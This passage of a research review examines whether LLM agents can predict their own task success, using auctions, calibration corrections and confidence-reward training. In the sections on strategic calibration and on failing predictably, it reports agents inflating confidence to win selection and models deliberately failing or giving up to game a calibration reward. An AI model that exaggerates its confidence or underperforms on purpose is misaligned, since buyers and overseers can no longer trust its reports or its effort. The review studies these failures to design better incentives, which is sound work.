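The gains also depended on relevant past results. Correction helped most on SPIQA, and the calibrator's training data included a separate part of that dataset. Its programming examples came from competitions rather than scientific work, and on SciCode the corrected auction beat the single model by only 0.2 points. SPIQA also suited an auction because the two models had different strengths. Grok found the right material more often (85% versus 67%), while Qwen more often gave high-scoring answers. The auction sent 81% of the searching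 to Grok and about a third of the reasoning, mostly the harder questions, to Qwen.

### Agents that exaggerate to win

A correction learned from past reports works only if agents keep reporting in the same way. MarketBench's simulated auctions used forecasts that Fradkin and Krishnan had collected without offering the models any work, so the models had no reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models do have a reason to exaggerate.

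Six agents, built on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each produced a piece of work and reported a confidence in it. A coordinator would use only the two pieces with the highest confidence. The researchers kept the work and the evidence fixed and asked each agent for its confidence again under different payoffs. When the agents stood to gain from being selected, they reported confidence 22 percentage points higher on average than when the second request was neutral. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

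Adding a payment based on the Brier score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. An agent paid only by the Brier score earns the most, on average, by reporting its true belief, but here the agent also benefits from being selected. Overstating its belief by d lowers its expected Brier payment by only d² times the weight the buyer gives the score. With a weight of $1, exaggerating by 10 points costs one cent on average, so an agent just below the cutoff will exaggerate if selection is worth more than a cent.

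Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to remove this incentive. The simpler one subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's payment, so that only the Brier score influences the report. The other also charges an agent for any loss its selection causes other agents, and credits it for work that an audit finds good. Agents that could look up the expected payoff of every possible report crossed the cutoff 75.3% of the time with the Brier payment alone, compared with 2.1% under the first rule and 0.8% under the second.

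Both rules require the buyer to know how much each agent gains from being selected, and to check a random sample of the work, including work it didn't select. The rules also only make an agent report its actual estimate; they don't correct errors in that estimate. If Gemini's actual estimate is that it will pass 93% of its repairs, the figure it reports will still be 12 points too high.

### Paying for the result

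*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which each model's provider makes the prediction and bears the risk. For a task worth V, each provider states a probability of success p and a cost c, which give it a score of V × p − c. The highest positive score wins. The winner receives V minus the runner-up's score if the buyer accepts the work, and pays the buyer the runner-up's score if the buyer rejects it.

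Suppose a task is worth $10. Agent A has a 60% chance of success and a cost of $1, so it scores $5 if it reports both truthfully. Agent B has an 80% chance and a cost of $2, so it scores $6 and wins. B receives $5 for a success and pays $5 for a failure, which leaves an average profit of $1 after costs. If A claims a 90% chance instead, its score rises to $8 and it wins. But A then receives $4 for a success and pays $6 for a failure, so at its true success rate of 60% it loses an average of $1 per task after costs.

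A's claim affects whether it wins but not what it receives after winning, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The rule also protects the buyer. When A wins, the buyer pays $4 for $10 of work if the task succeeds, and receives $6 if it fails. The buyer is $6 better off either way, as long as it grades the work correctly.

An agent that overestimates its chances by mistake makes the same bid as one that lies about them. If A mistakenly predicts a 90% chance of success, it will still win the task over the better agent and lose $1 on average. The payment rule moves the cost of overconfidence from the buyer to the agent's owner, who then has a reason to correct the forecasts or stop bidding, but it doesn't make the agent better at predicting its own success. The owner must also be able to pay for failures, so Chen and colleagues suggest that each provider keep money in reserve.

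The total loss from choosing the wrong agent provably grows at most in proportion to the errors in forecasting and grading. In a simple case with perfect grading, if every forecast is within 10 percentage points of the truth, the wrong choice loses at most 20% of the task's value. The loss reaches 20% when the best agent's forecast is 10 points too low and the chosen agent's is 10 points too high.

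Chen and colleagues tested the auction on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For each model, a separate small neural network predicted from the question whether the model's answer would be correct, so the models didn't state any probabilities themselves. The auction had the best average quality over a range of costs on all six sets of questions, but sometimes by only a small margin. It scored 0.785 on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, compared with 0.783 for the best rival router, and 0.805 on simple Python problems, compared with 0.775.

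The market would work much better if agents had even a little accurate private information about which tasks they would pass. In a further test, moving each prediction a tenth of the way towards the true result raised the MMLU score from 0.785 to 0.900. Using the model's results on similar past questions, a more realistic source of information, raised it only to 0.789.

### Bidding with a plan

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each agent submits a short plan for the task rather than a probability. The estimated cost is the model's price per token multiplied by the length of the plan, because longer plans tend to lead to longer runs and more failures. The estimated value depends mainly on scores from 0 to 5 given by all the competing agents, including the plan's author, and partly on a measure of how varied the plan's wording is. The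 plan with the best balance of value and cost wins.

Agents cheaper than the provisional winner then see winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and may submit a second, better plan. The final winner carries out its plan. On average, the bidding and judging account for less than 1% of the total computing cost.

The experiment tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 753 search and coding tasks that experts had timed. The smallest model passed about 90% as many tasks as the largest when the tasks took a person up to six seconds, but only about a fifth as many when they took between 12.5 minutes and an hour. These are good conditions for a market, because the cheap agent is nearly as good as the largest on some tasks and far worse on others.

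| | Largest model alone | Strategy auction |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks passed | 63.8% | 67.3% |
| Search price per million tokens | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Coding tasks passed | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Coding price per million tokens | $0.36 | $0.27 |

Across both kinds of task, the auction reduced use of the largest model by 52% and cost by 35%. It also passed more tasks than any of the four routers that Alazraki and colleagues tested for comparison. Three of those routers chose a model from the task description alone, so a plan seems to contain useful information that the description doesn't. However, the published costs are average prices per million tokens, so they would overstate the savings from a small model that needed more tokens to finish.

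The jury may explain some of the auction's success. When the auction had no second round of bids, the largest model contributed the most to the results at every level of difficulty, even where it wasn't chosen most often. Alazraki and colleagues take this as a sign that its judgments of the plans helped. With the second round, one of the smaller models usually contributed the most. Both versions replace an agent's opinion of its own chances with several agents' opinions of a visible plan. Judging a plan may be easier than predicting success from a bug report, but the experiment didn't compare the two directly. All four agents also came from one model family, whereas agents from different companies, with money at stake, would have reason to mark down their rivals' plans.

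## Can a record of past results correct the predictions?

A record of past results can correct the overall level of a model's predictions, but there is much less evidence that it helps the model tell which tasks it will pass. Someone with such a record can show the model a summary, let the model go through its results one by one in a single conversation, or adjust the model's predictions afterwards. Adjusting the predictions is the most reliable method, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

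### Telling the model its record

In a follow-up to MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan put a short history card before the usual question. They compiled each card from the same model's results on the other tasks, leaving out the one it was about to forecast. This is the card for Claude Opus 4.5 on one SymPy repair:

| Line on the card | Figure for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Other tasks attempted | 92 |
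| Pass rate | 81.5% |
| Mean stated probability | 76.6%, underconfident by 4.9 points |
| Actual token use | 2.4 times its estimates |
| Other SymPy tasks | 21 tasks, 85.7% passed, 68.0% stated |

The card began with an instruction for Opus to use the summary as a prior, the estimate to start from before considering the task itself. It ended with an instruction to update on the evidence in the task and be willing to move away from the average if the details clearly supported that. The line about SymPy appeared only because Opus had results for at least five other tasks from that project.

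Each card leaves out the task being predicted, so it shows a slightly higher pass rate if the model failed that task than if it passed. Opus passed 75 of the 93 tasks. Its card for this repair showed 81.5%, which is 75 of 92, so it must have failed the repair. If it had passed, the card would have shown 74 of 92, or 80.4%. Here the pass rates and the reported underconfidence all gave Opus reason to raise its estimate for a repair that it didn't complete.

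The card clearly improved the forecasts of success, averaged over the six models and 93 tasks:

| Measure | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated probability | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Pass rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Brier score | 0.1835 | 0.1693 |
| ECE | 0.1065 | 0.0616 |
| Median ratio of estimated to actual tokens | 0.19 | 0.25 |

To see whether the models also became better at judging individual tasks, we can compare them with a forecaster that always predicts the pass rate on each card. If a model passed k of the 93 tasks, that forecaster's Brier score is k × (93 − k) / 92². This is 75 × 18 / 8,464, or 0.160, for Opus, and averages 0.169 over the six models. With the card, the models scored 0.1693, which is no better than repeating the pass rate.

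The size of the improvement also suggests that the card only corrected the average level of the forecasts. Before the card, the squared gap between mean stated probability and pass rate averaged 0.0141 over the six models. Shifting each model's forecasts to the right average would have lowered the Brier score by that amount, and the card lowered it by 0.0142. The published averages can't rule out a more complicated mixture, such as one model judging tasks better and another judging them worse, but they show no sign that the models learned anything new about individual repairs.

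The card did little to improve the token forecasts. If Opus had multiplied its average forecast of 14,774 tokens by the 2.4 on its card, it would have predicted about 35,500, close to the actual average of 35,820. Yet with the card, the typical forecast across all six models was still only a quarter of actual use. This may be partly because the card gave the pass rate directly but gave only a multiplier for tokens, so a model had to work out what it would have guessed without the card and then multiply. A buyer can instead get a forecast without the card and multiply it themselves.

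Better forecasts didn't raise the average profit in the simulated auctions either. It fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, while the shortfall against a bidder with perfect knowledge fell from $0.24 to $0.23. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the card can correct which model wins but not yet how much the buyer gains. The average doesn't measure the card's value well, though, because Gemini 3 Pro had earned 59% of the six models' reported profit. A card that made Gemini more cautious would lower the average even if it helped the other models, especially if the reported profits leave out the penalty for failure.

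For the live market, Fradkin and Krishnan turned the card into a stricter rule. A model had to start from its past pass rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if the task gave direct evidence of being easier than average. This counts overconfidence twice, because a pass rate is measured from results and contains no overconfidence to subtract. On the 93-task results, Gemini would start from 68% and GPT-5.2 from 81%, although both passed the same number of tasks. The rule penalizes models for past overconfidence more than it corrects their forecasts.

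With this rule, the market solved 28 of 50 tasks, compared with 23 in the rerun without it. But the market had solved 29 in the first run without the rule, so the result is within the variation between runs.

### A longer record

A longer and more detailed record doesn't necessarily help much more. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had each model play 50 rounds of a game they first called the Credence Calibration Game. In each round the model answers a multiple-choice question about a common misconception and states its confidence. At 90% confidence it gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one, and at 99% it gains 60 or loses 187. Before every new question, the model then sees a replay of all 50 rounds, with the scores and a running verdict such as "overconfident".

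Used alone, the replay lowered the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.279 across four models and three sets of questions. AUROC rose for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. It fell for o3-mini (0.720 to 0.684) and gpt-oss-20B (0.721 to 0.692), the two models with the highest AUROC without the replay.

The full method reduced the ECE by 58%, to 0.130. However, it includes an instruction to think step by step, which alone lowered the ECE to 0.166. Average accuracy also rose from 64% to 78%, so part of the improvement came from better answers rather than better self-assessment. The models stated their confidence along with an answer, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts made before starting a task.

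### Living through the results

Barkan and colleagues had models attempt tasks themselves instead of reading about past results. In the second of their three experiments, a model received nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python problem from BigCodeBench. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 otherwise. The earlier offers, decisions, code and results all stayed in the conversation.

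The instructions told the model to maximize its profit. They also warned that some contracts were very hard and that failing an accepted one was a sign of overconfidence. The model could not use hidden reasoning to solve the problem before deciding whether to accept.

Barkan and colleagues filled the contracts with problems that either all or none of their earlier models had solved. They replaced some of these problems for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They wrote out every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable problems, 2⁹ = 512 in total, and drew a random problem for each place. Half the contracts at each place were therefore solvable, and earlier results in a sequence did not help predict the next one. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make nothing on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn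 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits the most, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, with mean stated probabilities above 50%.

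These gains came mostly from the models declining more contracts. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, most other models' improved only slightly, and several smaller models' got worse. A model can earn more without ranking its tasks any better, as an invented example shows. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of success to 80% of the problems it can solve and 40% of those it can't, and a 70% chance to all the others. If it accepts everything above 50%, it takes every contract and makes nothing. If it keeps the same estimates but accepts only the contracts it rates at 90%, then for every 100 contracts offered it wins $40 and loses $20, an average profit of 20 cents per contract offered.

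Some of the remaining overconfidence is understandable because nine contracts are little experience to learn from. A model that accepted the first eight and passed four of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Models also received no feedback on whether they would have passed the contracts they declined, so a model that had become too cautious would have no evidence of it.

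### Rational choices from wrong estimates

If a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the chance of success. For a model that estimates its chance at 80%, the calculated profit is 60 cents, so accepting is rational given that estimate. If its true chance is 50%, the estimate is wrong and the model will make nothing on average.

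Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed from their estimates. For each amount of money a model had won or lost so far, they found the stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

The cutoff also shows how much a model dislikes risk. At the cutoff, written P, accepting and declining are equally attractive to a model that has w dollars:

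P × u(w + 1) + (1 − P) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is utility, the value that the model's choices imply it puts on each amount of money. Rearranging gives

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − P) / P

A model with a cutoff of 50% gives equal weight to winning and losing a dollar, while a model with a cutoff of 80% gives winning a dollar only a quarter of the weight of losing one. All the models were risk averse, whatever they had won or lost so far.

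Risk aversion explains how Sonnet 3.5 could decline many more contracts after only a modest fall in its estimates. If it accepts only contracts where it estimates at least an 80% chance of success, then lowering an estimate from 85% to 75% makes it decline. A model with a 50% cutoff would accept the contract in both cases. Sonnet's caution therefore made up for some of its overconfidence. On tasks where its estimates were accurate or too low, the same caution might lead it to turn down profitable work.

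The evidence that the models are rational is weaker than it seems. The models wrote the probability and the decision in the same short reply, so the two were unlikely to conflict often. Barkan and colleagues also required utility to rise with money, but the second equation makes this true for any cutoff between 0% and 100%, so no model could have failed that part of the test. The high cutoffs may partly reflect the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

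### Correcting the numbers from outside

A user who doubts that a model will apply its record properly can apply it for the model. The standard method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and results:

corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns the result back into a probability. It is easier to follow in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

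corrected odds = e^b × (stated odds)^a

Suppose a model passed 60% of past tasks where it stated a 90% chance of success, 50% where it stated 80%, and a third where it stated 50%. The fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.69, so the corrected odds are half the square root of the stated odds.

| Stated probability | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 | 60% |
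| 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |

If the model's forecast for a new task is then 95%, its odds are 19. The corrected odds are 2.18, which is a probability of 69%. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds, so the user has to cap it first, perhaps at 99%.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out b. It can move forecasts towards 50% but not past it, so it can't correct a model that forecasts a 90% chance of success but passes less than half the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared the two methods on small models answering questions, using half the answers to fit each correction and the other half to test it. For Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling and to 0.008 with Platt scaling. ECE was below 0.04 after Platt scaling in all four comparisons.

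The corresponding figure for agents is less secure. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its finished patches and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. They mention no separate test set, so they may have fitted and tested the correction on the same 100 tasks. An ECE of 0.01 would be remarkably low on new tasks. If the true pass rate is 35%, even a forecaster that correctly states 35% for each of 100 new tasks will have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, by luck alone. Fitting and testing on the same tasks removes most of that error, because the fit makes the mean corrected probability equal the observed pass rate. (Rotating which tasks are left out of the fit could have a similar effect.)

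The correction should still help on new tasks of the same kind, since the original estimates were 39 points too high. But the reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the corrected probabilities are probably close to the 35% pass rate. A buyer would learn little more from them than from the pass rate.

Platt scaling can't improve the ranking if its slope a is positive, because a higher stated probability then always becomes a higher corrected one. Every pair of tasks keeps its order, so AUROC stays the same. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Platt scaling changed AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors for agents on a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service test, but it changed a proper score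 of their confidence over whole runs by about 43 standard errors.

Even after past results are used to correct a model's predictions, a user who wants to avoid failures can still have to give up many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% by discarding the model's least confident answers, the user would also have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

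Separate corrections for different kinds of task can change the order of the predictions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes "local" Platt scaling, which fits a separate a and b for each cluster of similar tasks. In Opus's MarketBench results, a correction for SymPy alone would raise its average estimate on those tasks from 68% to about 86%, while the estimates for other projects would stay near 80%, so the SymPy repairs would move from below the others to above them. The new information comes entirely from the record. With only 21 SymPy tasks, though, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%, so the new order might be wrong.

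Zhou and colleagues use both kinds of correction in their *Agora* auction. The calibrator first corrects predictions separately for each group of similar tasks. It can then apply the Platt formula a second time, adjusting a and b slightly whenever the buyer checks a result, so that the correction adapts if an agent's errors change over time.

### Does a model know more than its record?

If a model has information about its own abilities that other models lack, it should predict its own results better than they can from the same record. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on the academic questions of MMLU. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on about 10,000 examples showing whether Llama had answered a question correctly. Each model then predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer a new question correctly. The researchers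 repeated the test with Qwen's record. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Llama's results | Qwen's results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Qwen predicted Llama's results about as well as Llama did. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be just as accurate as Llama's predictions (77.6%) or Qwen's (78.2%). The accuracy comparison that Xiao and colleagues emphasize is therefore uninformative.

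Measured by AUROC, models may be very slightly better at predicting their own results than another model's. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two predictions of the other model average 0.743, a difference of about 0.01. For two pairs of smaller models, the differences are 0.009 and 0.005. All three differences favor self-prediction but could easily be due to chance, and they are too small to matter to most buyers.

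A model's skill at prediction matters much more than whether it is predicting its own results. In a test without training, Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of all five models Xiao and colleagues tried. It predicted Mistral 7B's results with an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral's own predictions scored 0.633.

Records from other models can also help predict whether a model's answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the combined records of eight models to judge whether an answer from any of them was correct. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, this "generalized correctness model" had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on Llama's record. It also did better on answers by Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, than a predictor trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853). The same questions tend to be hard for different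 models, so one model's results are informative about another's.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. It resembles the history card but uses individual cases instead of averages. For each answer to be judged, they retrieved the five most similar cases from the record and put them in the prompt. When Qwen3 32B judged the answers of Gemma 3 27B, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3 8B ranked the answers slightly worse with the examples than without them.

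The result for the larger model suggests that a history card for agents would work better if it listed the most similar past repairs and their outcomes. MarketBench's card gave only averages, which are the same or nearly the same for every task in a project, so they do little to distinguish one task from another. It is still uncertain whether similar bug reports are as informative as similar exam questions.

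*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also found that a record of past behavior improved models' predictions about themselves. Models were asked to predict how their behavior would vary between situations, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. When they saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the results. When they also saw their own measured history, the correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, reached 0.28.

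Most of the tests measure behavior rather than success, but one measures how a model's ability varies between subjects. On that test, the model's predictions from its own history had a correlation of 0.10, the analyst's predictions 0.19, and the average results of the other models 0.83. If other models have already tried the same kind of task, their results may be the best record available.

However, agreement between models can hide a model's advantage in predicting its own success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) note that two models typically both succeed or both fail on 75–80% of questions, so how difficult a question is for one model predicts the other's success quite well. They trained simple predictors on the internal activity of three small models as these read a question, then tested the predictors on questions where one model was right and the other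 wrong. Predictors that used a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% over those that used another model's on factual questions, but no advantage in mathematics.

This is evidence that a model's internal activity carries some private information about whether it remembers a fact. The 5% probably overstates the practical value of this information, because the questions were selected so that the outsider's own sense of what it knows would mislead it. A model may also be unable to put this information into words when a user asks for a probability. Repairing software involves both remembering facts and reasoning at length, so it's unclear which of the two results is more relevant.

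### When a record misleads

A record from easier tasks can make forecasts worse on harder ones. Opus's MarketBench card listed a pass rate of about 81% and slight underconfidence. If Opus had copied that pass rate as its forecast on the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, its forecasts would have been 54 points too high instead of 37. The same copying would have improved Gemini's forecasts, from 77 points too high to 59. Because of the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured, a correction that fits one level of difficulty tends to be wrong at another.

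Changing the subject can also make a predictor less well calibrated, even if it still ranks answers well. Xiao and colleagues trained their generalized model on MMLU and tested it on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting its predictions with 5% of the TriviaQA examples, roughly 700, lowered the ECE to 0.031. A buyer with a good record of one kind of work may therefore need only a modest number of new results to reuse it on another. That isn't guaranteed, because *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction can transfer from one dataset or model to another but fail in the reverse direction.

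A new version of a model can make its record obsolete. Based on GPT-5.2's MarketBench record, a user would add 17 points to its forecasts. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already at least 16 points overconfident on Sánchez's document questions, and adding those 17 points would have pushed its confidence above 100%. The two tests are very different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new version, but it shows the danger of applying one model's correction to another just because they're in the same family.

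A change of scaffold can make past results as misleading as a change of model can. The history cards used results from the stronger scaffold, where GPT-5.2 had solved far more of the common repairs than in the plainer one. If the live market's cards also used these results, they gave the models starting points that were much too high for the plainer tools available there. A useful record should state the model version, scaffold, time limit and budget behind each result.

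Even a record from the right set-up is noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. The pass rate calculated from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. That variation comes from repeating the same tasks. A record from a sample of tasks has additional error, because the sample may happen to contain unusually easy or hard ones.

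The problem is worst for records of one type of task. MarketBench's card included a line about a project once the model had five other results from it. If a model passed four of those five, its true pass rate on that project could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. One standard remedy is to combine the project's record with the overall record, for instance by adding 20 imaginary tasks at the overall pass rate of 80%. Two passes out of five would then give (2 + 16) / 25, or 72%, instead of 40%. The imaginary tasks matter less as the project's results accumulate.

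A market produces results mainly for the agents it hires. An underconfident agent that rarely wins work therefore gets few results that could show it should bid more. An overconfident agent's record grows quickly, but it covers only the jobs that its own forecasts helped it win. A buyer can fill these gaps by assigning some tasks at random, though this sometimes means using an agent that seems worse for the job.

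## Can models be trained to predict their own results?

Yes, at least for small models. Training that rewards accurate confidence greatly reduces overconfidence and makes models somewhat better at predicting which tasks they will complete. The experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on short questions and simulated tasks, so it's unclear how much this training would improve the largest models' predictions on real software repairs.

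### What ordinary training rewards

Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

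*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) explains that ordinary training can even discourage honest reports of failure. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, then makes everything the model wrote in the better attempts more likely and everything in the worse ones less likely. If an agent fails and correctly reports it, the attempt still scores below average, so the honest report becomes less likely too. Training also reinforces a mistaken report of failure when the agent has in fact succeeded.

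### Rewarding an accurate forecast

Damani and colleagues' method subtracts the squared error of the model's confidence from the usual reward:

reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated probability. If the true chance of being right is q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² with probability q, and a wrong one earns −p² otherwise. The average is

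q × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q) × p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Stated probability | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

With this reward, Qwen had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 62%, about the same as with ordinary training. Its Brier score of 0.21 was roughly 10% better than the score it would have got by always stating 62%, so the model had learned more than its average success rate.

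The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward improved calibration much more than the analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

In this experiment the model stated its confidence after answering, but the same reward could apply to a forecast made before answering. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

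### Can a model gain by failing predictably?

A model can gain by failing on purpose if the reward puts too much weight on calibration. Suppose the reward is only the negative squared error, −(p − y)², where p is the model's stated chance of success and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that has a 70% chance of success and states 70% gets an average reward of −0.21, but it could get 0, the highest possible reward, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%.

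When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*).

Damani and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because an honest model earns q² on average, which is never negative and rises with the chance of success. Doubling the penalty brings the problem back. An honest model then earns an average of q − 2q(1 − q), or q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong.

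Tan and colleagues saw this happen on a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost over half its accuracy on the hard questions but less than a sixth on the easy ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit this reward.

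A reward can still train a model badly even if the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards has this property. It uses the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, which heavily penalizes confident errors. On the harder mathematics set, accuracy on the easy problems was 33% after training with this reward, compared with 53% after training with the correctness-only reward. One possible reason is that the formula gives little reward for progress on problems the model usually fails. If a model reports its chance of success accurately, raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.016 to its average reward, compared with 0.10 under the correctness-only reward.

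Kalai and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, proposed the payoffs behind that score in a 2026 *Nature* paper. According to Tan and colleagues, Kalai's group argues that scoring models on accuracy alone encourages guessing.

### Training an agent over a whole task

Zhu applied a simpler reward to agents that answer questions by querying a database. After seeing the result of its query, the agent reported, yes or no, whether its answer was correct. For the first two thirds of training, it received a bonus of 0.1 if this report was accurate.

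With ordinary training, 44.4% of the answers that a 7-billion-parameter agent reported as wrong were actually right. The bonus reduced this to 7.7%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.1% to 76.5%. However, Zhu's other figures imply that the agent also missed more failures. It reported only about 1.6% of its answers as wrong, down from 6.6%. Correct reports of failure fell from about 3.9% to 1.5% of all answers, although nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong.

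Yes-or-no reports give an agent no reason to distinguish a 55% chance of being correct from a 95% one, because it earns the bonus most often by reporting "correct" whenever its chance is above 50%.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, trained an agent to state a probability of eventual success with every action. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B in three simulated environments: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Every step was labelled with the final outcome of its attempt, and the reward for confidence was one minus the squared error between the stated probability and that outcome.

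The first experiment used recordings of the untrained agent. At each step, the model earned rewards for reproducing the recorded action and for stating a confidence close to the recorded outcome. On new recordings, the AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length alone | Trained, adjusted for these two |
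|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The fourth column shows that part of this gain should be discounted, because a predictor that used only how far the attempt had gone and how much the agent had written did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. The trained agent's adjusted scores are still well above chance, unlike the untrained agent's. The WebShop result is the least certain because it is based on only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

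The exact reward formula made little difference. On WebShop, six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward.

In the second experiment, the agent made six live attempts at each ALFWorld task and learned from them. The ranges below cover four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
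| Mean stated probability, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |

The agent became much better calibrated without completing fewer tasks. But much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning that success was rare. About 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer. Predicting that rate at every step would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

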